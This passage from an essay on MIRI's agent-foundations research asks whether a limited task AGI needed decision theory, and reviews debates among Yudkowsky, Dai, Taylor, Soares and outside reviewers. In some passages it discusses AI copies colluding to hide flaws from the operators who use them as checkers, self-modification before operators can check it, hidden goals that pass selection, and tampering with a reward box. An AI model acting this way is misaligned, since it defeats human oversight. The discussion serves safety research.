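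Linda Linsefors, who read the exchange, pointed out that the LDT agent also has to know its opponent's history. A son of CDT might hide its origin, or at least make the LDT agent unsure of it. Suppose the LDT agent cannot tell whether it faces a flexible successor or a stubborn agent that will never give it more than $5. If it insists on $9.99, it gets that amount from the flexible one and nothing from the stubborn one, while accepting $5 gets it $5 from either. Insisting yields more on average only if the chance of a flexible opponent is more than about 50 percent. The son of CDT therefore only has to make the LDT agent think it is about as likely to be stubborn as flexible. But hiding its origin could be difficult if the LDT agent is a superintelligence that can inspect the laboratory where people built its opponent.

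### Whether a first AGI would meet such an opponent

Cohen had another objection, which he considered sufficient by itself. He argued that if the first AGI is unbounded, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building anything that could challenge it. A bounded AGI meets his standard for success only if it can also prevent such challengers. Once people know how to build an AGI that does this, he argued, they gain nothing more by giving it a better decision theory than CDT.

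Cohen's reply is strong for a task AGI whose job is to prevent later AI from destroying the world. If the AGI succeeds, the LDT opponent in the ultimatum game never exists, and if it fails, humanity has a much bigger problem than a bad bargain. The reply is weaker for an unbounded Sovereign, which might run for billions of years and meet minds from elsewhere whose creation it could not have prevented.

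A rival project could complete its own AGI in the months before the first system finishes its job, and that AGI might try to threaten or bargain with the first one. But the operators do not have to let their system negotiate. They can refuse on its behalf or keep it from receiving messages at all, and an engineering system that cannot make concessions is a poor target for threats. The operators would still be open to threats, whatever decision theory their system followed.

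Not everyone agreed that a limited system could do without decision theory. In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's influence on the field, one participant presumed that people would need decision theory for an AI built for a pivotal act, though not ethics or most other philosophy. The examples were an AI that enforces a ban on building AI and one that only uploads human minds. The first might face opponents who try to predict its responses. Decision theory would then matter for the task itself, which is an argument for choosing a task like uploading instead.

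### Whether an AI could repair its own decision theory

Eli Tyre, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, later asked why anyone had thought people must get decision theory right at the start. The early Singularity Institute, as MIRI called itself until 2013, imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself into a superintelligence, and expected many of the seed's parts to be flawed. Tyre wondered why the AI would not notice, as the institute's researchers had, that its decision theory made it exploitable, and replace that theory along with the other faulty parts. In response, Wei Dai reposted the exchange between Cohen and Yudkowsky.

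The one answer in the exchange is that a CDT agent judges every proposed repair by CDT, much as an agent judges changes to its goal by that goal. It therefore ends up as Son-of-CDT and never reaches LDT, however clever it becomes.

One participant in Tyre's thread accepted the comparison with values and suggested that an AI could get around the problem by being "decision-theoretically corrigible". It would avoid actions that depend on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help them sort the question out. Another participant thought that decision theories converge more than this suggests. They argued that beliefs do not always converge either, since an agent that gives something zero probability will never come to believe it, but few people conclude that beliefs are a matter of choice. This participant guessed, with little confidence, that actual minds would all fall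 into one broad class of decision theories.

The suggestion about corrigibility would suit a task AGI very well. CDT and LDT agree about ordinary engineering decisions, so the system would lose little by stopping to ask its operators about decisions where the two theories disagree. If the system leaves its operators in control, they can repair its decision theory themselves, without having to judge the repair by CDT. A mistake that would be permanent in a Sovereign could then be corrected in the next system.

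Dai would have preferred a seed AI that worked out decision theory by doing good philosophy rather than by consulting the decision theory it already had. Yudkowsky had rejected that idea in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer, and that anyone who did know would probably need little computing power to carry it out. He asked readers to imagine someone who had written a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

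Dai has argued for the opposite view, but he also thinks that an AI doing philosophy badly is a serious risk. He worries less that it would choose CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long. If the other agent knows that its commitments will be visible to the AI, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only deals that favor itself.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents that choose actions by their consequences have strong reasons to become updateless as soon as they can, which amounts to making many commitments at once. Since no real agent can work out everything first, each has to decide how long to think about the others before it commits. An AI in such a race would have a reason to change itself quickly, before its operators could check the change. The race is therefore a good reason to keep a task AGI from thinking about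 rival minds, rather than to equip it to win.

Dai also objects to people solving such problems on a deadline and building their answers into an AI. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that MIRI would get the answer wrong and believe it was right, not that it would fail and waste its donors' money. A task AGI avoids some of this risk because its designers do not have to build a final theory of rational choice into it.

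### What designers had to understand

Despite his concession, Yudkowsky still saw a reason to study LDT. In the same exchange he wrote that studying it "tells us ways we need to restrict" a task AGI that follows CDT. This is a type (b) claim because the designers need to understand LDT but don't have to build it into the machine.

He supported it with the programmers' maxim that if you write the most sophisticated program you can, you are not smart enough to debug it. He inferred that people should understand the theory one step beyond the program they build. He gave the example of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort and chose mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because they thought it was the best method they could grasp.

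The example works because programmers know exactly how the two methods differ and can say what they give up by choosing either one. Mergesort needs at most about 20 million comparisons to sort a million items. Quicksort is often faster in practice, but its simplest version needs about 500 billion comparisons if the list is already in order.

Nobody could learn LDT in this way, either in 2018 or since. Demski has explained that FDT requires an account of logical causality, meaning what else would be different if a calculation had a different result, and that no such account has appeared. If Yudkowsky's rule means that designers must understand LDT as well as programmers understand quicksort, they would have to finish the theory before building the simpler system, but if it means that they must know where CDT goes wrong, they already knew a good deal, since Yudkowsky stated his three conditions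 without a finished theory.

One restriction that he did not mention shows how useful the elementary results can be. Suppose a project runs two copies of its task AGI and has each check the other's designs. A copy gains 1 point for reporting a flaw that the other has hidden, and 10 points if its own hidden flaw goes unreported. The payoffs are the same as in the two-room game. CDT copies report each other's flaws, but LDT copies both keep quiet, and the operators build two faulty machines. CDT is therefore the safer theory for this purpose, even though it does worse in the two-room game.

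CDT does not guarantee honest checking, however. If the agent knows about the arrangement before the project copies it, and it can modify itself, it has a reason to become an agent that keeps quiet. So the ban on self-modification is useful here even without an outside opponent. One researcher said in a discussion with Dai that safety staff at the leading AI companies discuss decision theory in connection with copies of a model that monitor each other. The researcher expected that the models could probably collude, though it was unclear how. Dai considered this less central than the original concern. For a limited system it seems more pressing, because a project may have copies checking each other from the first day, while the opponent in the ultimatum game may never exist.

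Garrabrant made a related remark in a conversation that Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). He, Demski and Bensinger were explaining the subject to Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant separated three questions that people often run together:

- Whether an agent should think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm that may be running in several places.
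- Whether it should evaluate its options by what they cause, as CDT does, or by what they are evidence for, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does.
- Whether it should use everything it has learned, or be updateless and keep to the plan that looked best beforehand.

He thought most people around MIRI favored the algorithm view and updatelessness. But he mentioned that one could build tools with neither property, joking that the purpose would be to enslave them. The case of the two checkers gives a serious reason to want such tools, because a decision theory that is right for an ideal agent with its own goals can be wrong for a machine that people want to keep under control.

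### How much theory was enough

The 2021 conversation also shows that the theory was unfinished. Garrabrant was partly inclined to think that an ideal reasoner should be an updateless algorithm that follows EDT. But no real agent is an ideal reasoner, and he warned that naively pretending to be one "leads to catastrophe." Demski thought it reasonable to believe that updatelessness was doomed and that people would have to get its benefits some other way. He did not know how much of its information an updateless agent should ignore, or whether real agents have a single set of starting beliefs to go back to.

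Beckstead asked how similar two agents have to be before one should choose as if it controlled both. His example was a voter who wonders how many extra votes a candidate will get if he votes. Demski answered that it depends on how strongly the voter's decision is correlated with other people's. He added that voters who would change their minds because of such theories are a very small group, so each should act mostly as if he had one vote. Designers would face the same question if they trained their checker slightly differently from the system it checks. They would want to know how much difference is enough to prevent collusion, and Demski's answer does not give them a number.

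LDT also does not ensure good results between agents that both understand it. Demski describes a trap in which each of two players suspects that the other will cooperate one percent of the time with anyone who does the same, and never with anyone else. Each then does best by cooperating one percent of the time, and they continue to do so even though both would be better off if they always cooperated.

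Another of his examples involves a single agent, a program that has to turn left or right to reach a grocery store on the right. Suppose the program has somehow become certain that it will turn left. It then reasons that it could turn right only if its hardware failed, which would be bad, so it turns left. By Löb's theorem, a program that reasons this way can prove that it will turn left, because such a proof would make it do so. Preventing a task AGI from modeling other minds would not solve this problem. But ordinary planning programs avoid it by testing each action in a model of the world that leaves out their own code. That works as long as the code affects the world only through the actions it produces, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's first condition ensures.

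MIRI could hardly have planned to build a theory so far from ready into an AI, and Bensinger has denied that it ever did. He wrote that the main reason for the work was never a fear that people would fail to make AI "decision-theoretic" enough, or would build CDT into it by mistake. People around MIRI did not mind if correct reasoning arose in an AGI incidentally, as long as the system was safe and the properties that matter for alignment did not become obscure. Bensinger was troubled that CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behavior. He took this as evidence of large gaps in people's understanding of how decisions work, and expected that filling them would clarify many questions about optimization.

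This is a claim of type (c), and it is weaker than the reason Dai remembers. He recalls that Yudkowsky and others thought people had to solve decision theory fully before they built AGI, because otherwise the AI might give in to threats from distant minds or fail to cooperate with other AI systems. The two accounts may describe different people or different years. Dai has also called it a fluke that decision theory became so central to AI safety, and one participant in a discussion he started had heard that MIRI chose the subject partly because it had researchers available for it. So the attention decision theory received is not good evidence of how much a first system needed it.

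Later in Tyre's thread, two participants argued about whether anyone needs new theory. One agreed that people who study AI should understand the basic points, such as what CDT agents do when they meet copies of themselves, but said this requires only facts about existing theories, not a theory that works well in extreme cases. The other replied that even quite smart people still disagree about these "basic" points, that nobody has described them formally, and that arguments about AI strategy often depend on them. He or she added that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones.

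Recent work suggests some of the dispute may be about how to describe the problem. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) attributes the puzzling recommendations to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, and finds that this gives the same advice. If that is right, the designers of a task AGI could leave its decision rule unchanged and decide separately which earlier commitments, if any, it should honor.

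Dai has mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to how philosophy makes progress. The participant in Tyre's thread who defended new theory no longer thought it worth much of their own time either, because they did not expect quick breakthroughs. They would still have invested in it in MIRI's position fifteen years earlier, in case the problem proved fairly straightforward, which so far it has not.

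## MIRI's general argument for theory before building

Considered separately, MIRI's research problems pose fairly little difficulty for a task AGI. It may never design a successor, its job may have a deadline, and the molecules it works with cannot predict its decisions. MIRI still thought people should study these problems before anyone built such a system, and its main reason did not depend on any single problem. It expected the first AI capable of a pivotal act to contain powerful reasoning that its builders did not understand. A theory of good reasoning might let them build one they did understand.

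### The argument in five steps

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote up the argument in early 2017 after conversations with Soares and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. MIRI introduced her post in its *February 2017 Newsletter* as an account of the "key motivations" for highly reliable agent design.

Taylor distinguishes top-level reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning. Subsystem reasoning is what the top level produces, and by default the designers do not know what algorithm it follows.

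The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, understand how it searches through possible moves and how it learns from games against itself. They do not know how its neural network picks out promising moves, and the network might be making its own predictions about where each move leads. But Taylor thought the search and the training explained most of AlphaGo's strength.

In another of her examples, a designer breeds programs to play video games by keeping the highest scorers and combining their code. The designer understands the breeding process completely, but with enough computing power, the programs themselves will end up doing the clever planning, by methods nobody chose.

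The argument is about consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. It has five steps:

1. "The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good consequentialist reasoning."
2. If AI development takes its usual course, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. These systems will therefore do their good consequentialist reasoning in subsystems.
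4. Reasoning that arises there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The usual course will therefore lead to AI that is capable of a pivotal act but has the wrong goals, and this will cause a catastrophe.

MIRI's researchers were trying to make step 2 false. They hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and get people to develop AI around it, so that designers could understand how the AI planned. Taylor pointed out that somebody would still have to give the AI the right goal.

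She also described other ways to avoid the danger. People could do the planning themselves and use AI as a tool. Ordinary methods might keep the important reasoning at the top level. Or researchers could learn to align a system whose planning is hidden, which was the main aim of Christiano's work. So even if the five steps describe the danger correctly, MIRI's theory is necessary only if all these alternatives fail.

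### Whether the first system must be a good planner

Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of the first step. He expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does on a Go board without modeling the physical world. He granted that some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to cause serious trouble, but he still thought limiting the domain was a promising approach.

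That is close to Yudkowsky's own plan for a task AGI, which would avoid nearly every subject its job did not require. Whether this works depends on the job, since a program that builds nanomachines needs a model of the physical world that a program proving chosen theorems can do without.

The reply to Cotton-Barratt treated this as a question about competition. General planning ability gives a project some advantage, and a safer project might have other advantages, such as more money. Christiano has described the same competitive pressure as a reason for MIRI's kind of research, because if people don't understand how good decision-making works, the planning methods they understand will tend to lose to methods they don't.

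Another reader asked why the argument needed its first step, since a powerful planner with a hidden goal would be dangerous even if it reasoned badly outside its specialty. The same reader thought that people and AI together would probably carry out the first pivotal act. Taylor had already considered having people do the planning, and worried that it would take a lot of labor and work less well than a superhuman planner. The reader said the argument applies to the combined system too, because people and machines together would have to choose a pivotal act from everything they could do, and the people might not understand how the system chose it.

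Suppose engineers ask an AI for the parts of a nanomachine one by one. The engineers are doing the planning if they understand why the machine needs each part, but the AI is doing it if they approve each part because the earlier ones worked. Keeping people involved therefore does not remove the problem unless they understand the reasons for what they approve.

### Why capable but opaque systems fit the argument

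Soares corrected Taylor, who had first written as though AI developers would need the simple core of good reasoning to make their systems highly capable. He suspected that good reasoning has a short description, but his point was that people who knew it could build systems that plan in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He wrote that he would be much less worried if he believed that nobody could build highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning. He expected that people could get a decisive advantage over everyone else with AI they did not understand, and that such AI would be much harder to align.

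In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein already warned that people might design generally intelligent systems before they understood reliable reasoning well enough to align one. The success of opaque systems therefore doesn't refute MIRI's argument. But the argument also doesn't support a need of type (a), in which a system cannot work without the theory. And "much harder to align" is a weaker claim than "impossible to align", so it leaves open how much a project would lose by going ahead without the theory.

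It also matters whether practitioners can learn enough without a formal theory. Taylor thought they might. AlphaGo's search handles part of the problem of logical uncertainty, since it has to choose which lines of play to calculate further, and nobody needed a full theory to write it. Later methods might handle more of the problem and be understood equally well. She reported MIRI's "strong intuition" that this would not happen, but said she was somewhat confused about the details. Cotton-Barratt could imagine either outcome.

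One reader was quite confident that the subsystems would become smarter than the top level, because they would be much better at quickly improving AI algorithms. The reader expected the subsystems to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description. If so, that is bad for safety and for MIRI's remedy, since a theory of the simple core might describe very little of what happens inside the system.

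### Whether hidden planning brings a random goal

Cotton-Barratt first thought that training would favor reasonable goals in many cases, because programs with unsuitable goals would do badly. He became less sure because of Taylor's example of Solomonoff induction, which tries every possible program as an explanation of its observations. In that example, with enough computing power, reasoners inside the hypotheses come to dominate the predictions.

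The reply was that programs with very different final goals may do the same things along the way. An AI whose goal is to finish its task and an AI whose goal is to get paper clips both have reason to gather resources and to perform well while people are choosing which AI to keep. Designers who select for good performance therefore can't tell from that performance which goal they have selected. But the person replying thought the goal might still match a task if the AI's survival depended directly on how well it did that task. This could help a project that needs only one job done, provided that the job resembles the training, but nobody can rehearse a pivotal act in full.

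Cotton-Barratt accepted that extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals would probably cause a catastrophe, but doubted that modestly powerful ones would. The other side answered that any system capable of a pivotal act is extremely powerful. He replied that acts that stabilize the world might become possible before acts that destroy it. He also said there might never be one system capable of a pivotal act, only many systems with different goals. He wasn't sure that such a world would end in catastrophe, though it made him uneasy. The other side conceded that pivotal acts make sense mainly if one AI quickly gets ahead of the rest, but feared that many AI systems with the wrong goals would find ways to cooperate.

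### From the general argument to particular topics

Taylor admitted that someone could accept all five steps without seeing any reason to work on decision theory. She wrote that MIRI's choice of topics rested mostly on "intuitions that are (currently) hard to explicitly argue for". She added that one could instead study good reasoning by thinking about how to train AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

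She was also unsure how a task AGI fitted into the argument. Her best guess was that its builders would need to know less about good reasoning, and could perhaps avoid some of the problems in decision theory. The AGI's subsystems might also be small enough that they would not develop good planning on their own.

If the subsystems were that small, the argument would fail at its third step, and the builders would have much less need for a general theory of planning. But the system has to do engineering that no person can do, and nobody has shown that small subsystems are enough for that. The builders would also need some way to tell whether a subsystem had started to plan, which is a need of type (b). In 2018 Soares said he hoped MIRI's work would shed light on a related problem, whether anyone can set a limit, with no loopholes, on how much optimization happens inside a system. A good answer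 would be very useful for a task AGI, but logical induction and the Löbian results do not supply one.

### Solving an easier problem first

In 2015, MIRI described its method for finding problems in *MIRI's Approach*. It asked which parts of the challenge would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler, then narrowed the list by much the same criteria as in its 2014 agenda. The method's main assumption, which MIRI called controversial, was that problems found this way would matter for safety whatever kind of AI people eventually built.

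The main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with factories and laboratories attached, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In 2015 nobody could write its program, even though the task doesn't require working out human values, computing power is practically unlimited, and diamond can be defined exactly as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

If a box gave the computer a score, the program would be easy to describe. It would test every hypothesis about how the box works, drop those that did not fit the observations, and take the actions that the rest predicted would score highest. It would never need to examine what a hypothesis contained. But it would break open the box and change the score if it could. To make diamond, the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds. It must still be able to find them after it learns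 that atoms consist of smaller particles.

A task AGI told to make one kilogram of diamond would still have to know what in its model counts as diamond, so the example supports research on world-models for both limited and unlimited systems. It supports research on self-modification much less, because making a kilogram of diamond does not obviously require the system to modify itself.

A supervisor could instead press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful. MIRI agreed that this was much easier, but did not think it would always work when the machine was far more intelligent than its supervisor. Operators can check a task AGI's work as it goes along, so this method is more useful for a task AGI than for a Sovereign, as long as the operators understand what they are checking.

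MIRI considered testing essential but not enough. One reader of *MIRI's Approach* thought MIRI was making the problem unnecessarily hard, since developers could test safety on, say, a hundred childlike AGIs and carry the safest designs forward as the systems became more intelligent. MIRI illustrated the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had tested it in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have discovered this trick. Similarly, a childlike AGI could pass every test because it has not yet thought of the strategy an adult one would use.

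MIRI also argued from the history of chess that people who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power were probably not ready to solve it in practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, partly because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move does. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by working through all the possible games. No computer could do this in practice, but Shannon's description gave programmers the concepts they needed, and forty-six years later they had Deep Blue.

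Chess is good evidence that an impractical solution can be useful, but weaker evidence that people need one before building a practical system. MIRI itself supposed that neural network researchers could have got quite far without formal probability theory, though with more trouble making their systems reliable.

### Rockets without Newton

Yudkowsky made the case again in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It takes place in a world where people have aircraft and simple rockets but have not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, fears that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso doesn't see why the institute studies cannonballs.

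Beth's colleagues want to know how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Newton's laws give the required speed, about 7.9 kilometers per second, in a few lines of calculation. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth answers that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. She calls the cannonball problem "tiling positions", a reference to MIRI's tiling agents.

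One reader said the dialogue finally made them understand that MIRI's reason for studying decision theory was not that it expected AI to fail through bad decision theory. Another came away less convinced and found Taylor's post much clearer. The dialogue relies on readers knowing that a cannonball in orbit and a rocket on its way to the Moon obey the same laws. The dispute is over whether an ideal agent that approves its successors has as much in common with a machine that designs molecules.

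Several readers compared the story with real spaceflight. One objected that people can test rockets with much less risk than a superintelligence. Another noted that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practicing on easier problems, and took this as a hopeful sign for AI. A third said that astronauts already in orbit could head for the Moon by pointing at it as it rose over the horizon. A crude rule can therefore be good enough for one trip, but without the theory, nobody would know when to trust it. A task AGI also has only one task, and its builders might find a crude rule that works without being able to tell beforehand that it will.

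In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth tells Alfonso that it is too early to study maps of the Moon, because her colleagues cannot yet aim a rocket at anything. If nearly all the difficulty of alignment lies in aiming an AI at anything at all, as Yudkowsky thought possible, then giving the AI a more limited task makes alignment only slightly easier. This is probably MIRI's best explanation of why a limited system needed such general research.

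### Deconfusion

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim of this work deconfusion, which he defined as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His example was infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. He was still a worse mathematician than they were at twenty, but infinity no longer confused him because he could learn the better concepts others had since worked out.

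Soares did not expect machine learning researchers to use logical induction or functional decision theory. He valued logical induction because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. His colleague Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

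One of Soares's examples of a remaining confusion is directly relevant to a task AGI. AlphaGo cannot take over the world however much computing power it has, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Some dangers appear only when an AI reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. It can't require correct physics, since a hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is still reasoning about the real world. To keep an AI's thoughts within one subject, its developers have to be able to tell what it is thinking about. Deconfusion would meet that need, which is of type (b), though a good practical test might also meet it.

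Soares mostly made a broader claim. He thought that people would have to apply the enormous power of advanced AI precisely, and that concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still too vague for this. If the right concepts would help developers predict, notice and fix problems, the need is of type (c), and rough concepts might be enough. If developers will build an agent from the theory, they need exact mathematics, and the need is of type (a). MIRI had said for years that it did not expect developers to run its algorithms, but in 2018 it was also trying to create a new basis for building AI.

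### MIRI's changes of course

In its new program, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by gradually adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. The alternative would apply just as widely, but its designers would be able to see what it was doing. Soares did not expect it to match existing methods on speed. MIRI hired engineers to test ideas in software, mostly in the programming language Haskell, and continued its older research. While working on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem.

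Some at MIRI hoped the program would eventually let them attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. Soares explained in a footnote that this meant the problems of aligning AGI "to perform limited tasks", not everything needed for an autonomous system that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. So by 2018 MIRI had a limited system in mind when it judged the value of its most ambitious research. According to Dai, Taylor told him after 2016 that MIRI had been looking for recruits for a serious attempt to build AGI. Bensinger denied that MIRI's published strategy was a plan to build AGI.

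MIRI also decided to keep most new results private, partly because, as Soares explained, they might speed up AI development. Some results might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed anything up, so similar results would be safe to publish. But the results might instead be like probability theory, which is not enough to recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to developing programs that can. Soares also said that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about what publication might lead to.

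In December 2020 Soares reported "limited progress" on the directions MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. Senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach, and MIRI was regrouping and looking for other plans. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. A participant in a later discussion described Yudkowsky and Soares as discouraged and without a new direction they wanted to pursue themselves. The participant thought the best hope was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches.

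In 2023 MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience. It continued some technical research but had become more pessimistic about whether the work would have time to produce results.

The failure does not refute the five steps. If ordinary development produces powerful planners with the wrong goals, and nobody has found another way to build AI, trying to stop that development is a reasonable response. But the failure does count against the theory's usefulness, because even a correct theory would not help the first task AGI if the theory arrived too late. Because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the idea was wrong or the researchers ran out of time.

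### Ngo's account of the period

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that the aim of advancing alignment faster than AI capabilities did little to guide MIRI's deconfusion research. He believes this aim was at first only a background consideration, and became more important as more people in the field justified research by its likely consequences, an approach he associates with effective altruism. He thinks this approach made people less rational, because the future could go so many ways that anyone can find one in which their favorite research helps.

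That is a fair defense of curiosity-driven research against demands for an immediate payoff. But it doesn't help a project with a deadline choose among topics, and MIRI's leaders also justified their work by its consequences, even if those were very distant.

Ngo also says events have borne out Christiano's prediction that people might reach AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He still thinks theory is useful. In his view, both MIRI and Christiano valued an understanding of intelligence mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch, whereas he wants to use it to align neural networks that other people build without that understanding. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety, and took it up only about two years before he wrote this.

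In the discussion of his posts, one early contributor to the field said it had little connection with the AI systems now in development and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable kind of mathematics and philosophy. Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. The reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, although some subjects have stayed messy. Someone else added that very few people had tried to find such a theory, compared with the effort put into deep learning.

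One reader asked what kind of insight from agent foundations would help alignment but not capabilities. Soares describes one in his comparison with interval arithmetic. Another might be a reliable upper limit on how much planning goes on inside a system, if the builders of a task AGI could use it to know when to stop but nobody could use it to make the system plan better.

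## Outside reviewers and critics of the research

MIRI's case for theory depends on judgments that are hard to check, such as how much AI developers will understand without that theory. Several people outside MIRI studied the work closely, and most of them thought less of it than MIRI did. They usually asked whether the theory would help with the first powerful AI systems in general, and few considered a task AGI specifically.

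### The 2016 review

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project was deciding how much money to give MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent results it considered especially noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on proof checkers. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty: an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, two papers by Garrabrant and others at MIRI, and logical induction, which nobody had yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute.

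Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written results in detail. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews.

In its review, Open Philanthropy tried to judge how much solving the agenda's problems would reduce the risk from advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made. It commissioned the outside reviews to help with the second question. Its view of the work's relevance came mainly from its advisers and staff, including Daniel Dewey, who spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda.

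The advisers generally did not believe solving these problems would be crucial. Some thought solutions would be useful but hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

Advisers and outside reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the proof-checking paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Open Philanthropy estimated that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce as much as all five results in one to three years.

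The review missed some of what MIRI most wanted to show. MIRI thought logical induction was more impressive than its older work, but it had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. None of the five results was about decision theory. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about its progress, but a funder would then have had little evidence except MIRI's own opinion.

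Open Philanthropy called its judgment about relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could have significant value. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) said this was its largest grant to date. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year.

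The first grant is a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy thought of the theory. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and for the time its staff had spent on the review, and it had hopes for a newer research program on machine learning.

In 2017 Wei Dai objected to the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or favored an approach to alignment that used it, and he thought they might share a blind spot. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted people similarly inclined to criticize OpenAI, and two of the four advisers worked there.

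Someone who stressed that they were not speaking for Open Philanthropy replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving toward machine learning. They were critical of deep learning themselves but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea, and they agreed that Open Philanthropy had explained it badly. Dai responded by naming eight other people who knew MIRI's work, including Armstrong, Demski and Benson-Tilsen. Three of the eight had since joined MIRI.

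Dai's point is fair, because people who have chosen one approach tend to think less of its rival. But Christiano had worked on both, and his relative optimism might mean the others undervalued the work because they knew it less well. Open Philanthropy raised this possibility itself.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. They could not produce one that persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views, so he gave a simple version. He argued that if designers have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could lead to catastrophe in a system too capable for people to stop.

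He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would give designers the account they needed. If the work matured and people did relatively little other alignment research, he gave it a 20 percent chance of significantly helping designers build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for a reasonable amount of other research, and considered that the right figure for making decisions.

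Dewey's first reason was that he knew of no precedent. He understood HRAD as looking for a set of axioms that completely describes some part of good reasoning. The nearest existing examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and takes the actions with the best expected rewards. He could find no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI hoped for.

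He also saw how a correct theory could fail to help. Any method of approximating it on a real computer might lose the properties that made it attractive. Someone might also show that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how the network could fail. He guessed a 25 percent chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at all, and most of his hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017.

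Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. One reader suggested temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share data. They can use it to state requirements such as "a process that requests access will eventually get it" and check a design against them, though it does not describe the whole program or make it fast.

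This comparison is helpful for a task AGI, whose designers might want to guarantee that every machine it has built eventually stops after they press a button. A theory that let them state and check this requirement would be valuable even if it didn't cover how the AI designs molecules. The shutdown designs showed that the hard part is giving the AI an incentive to meet the requirement.

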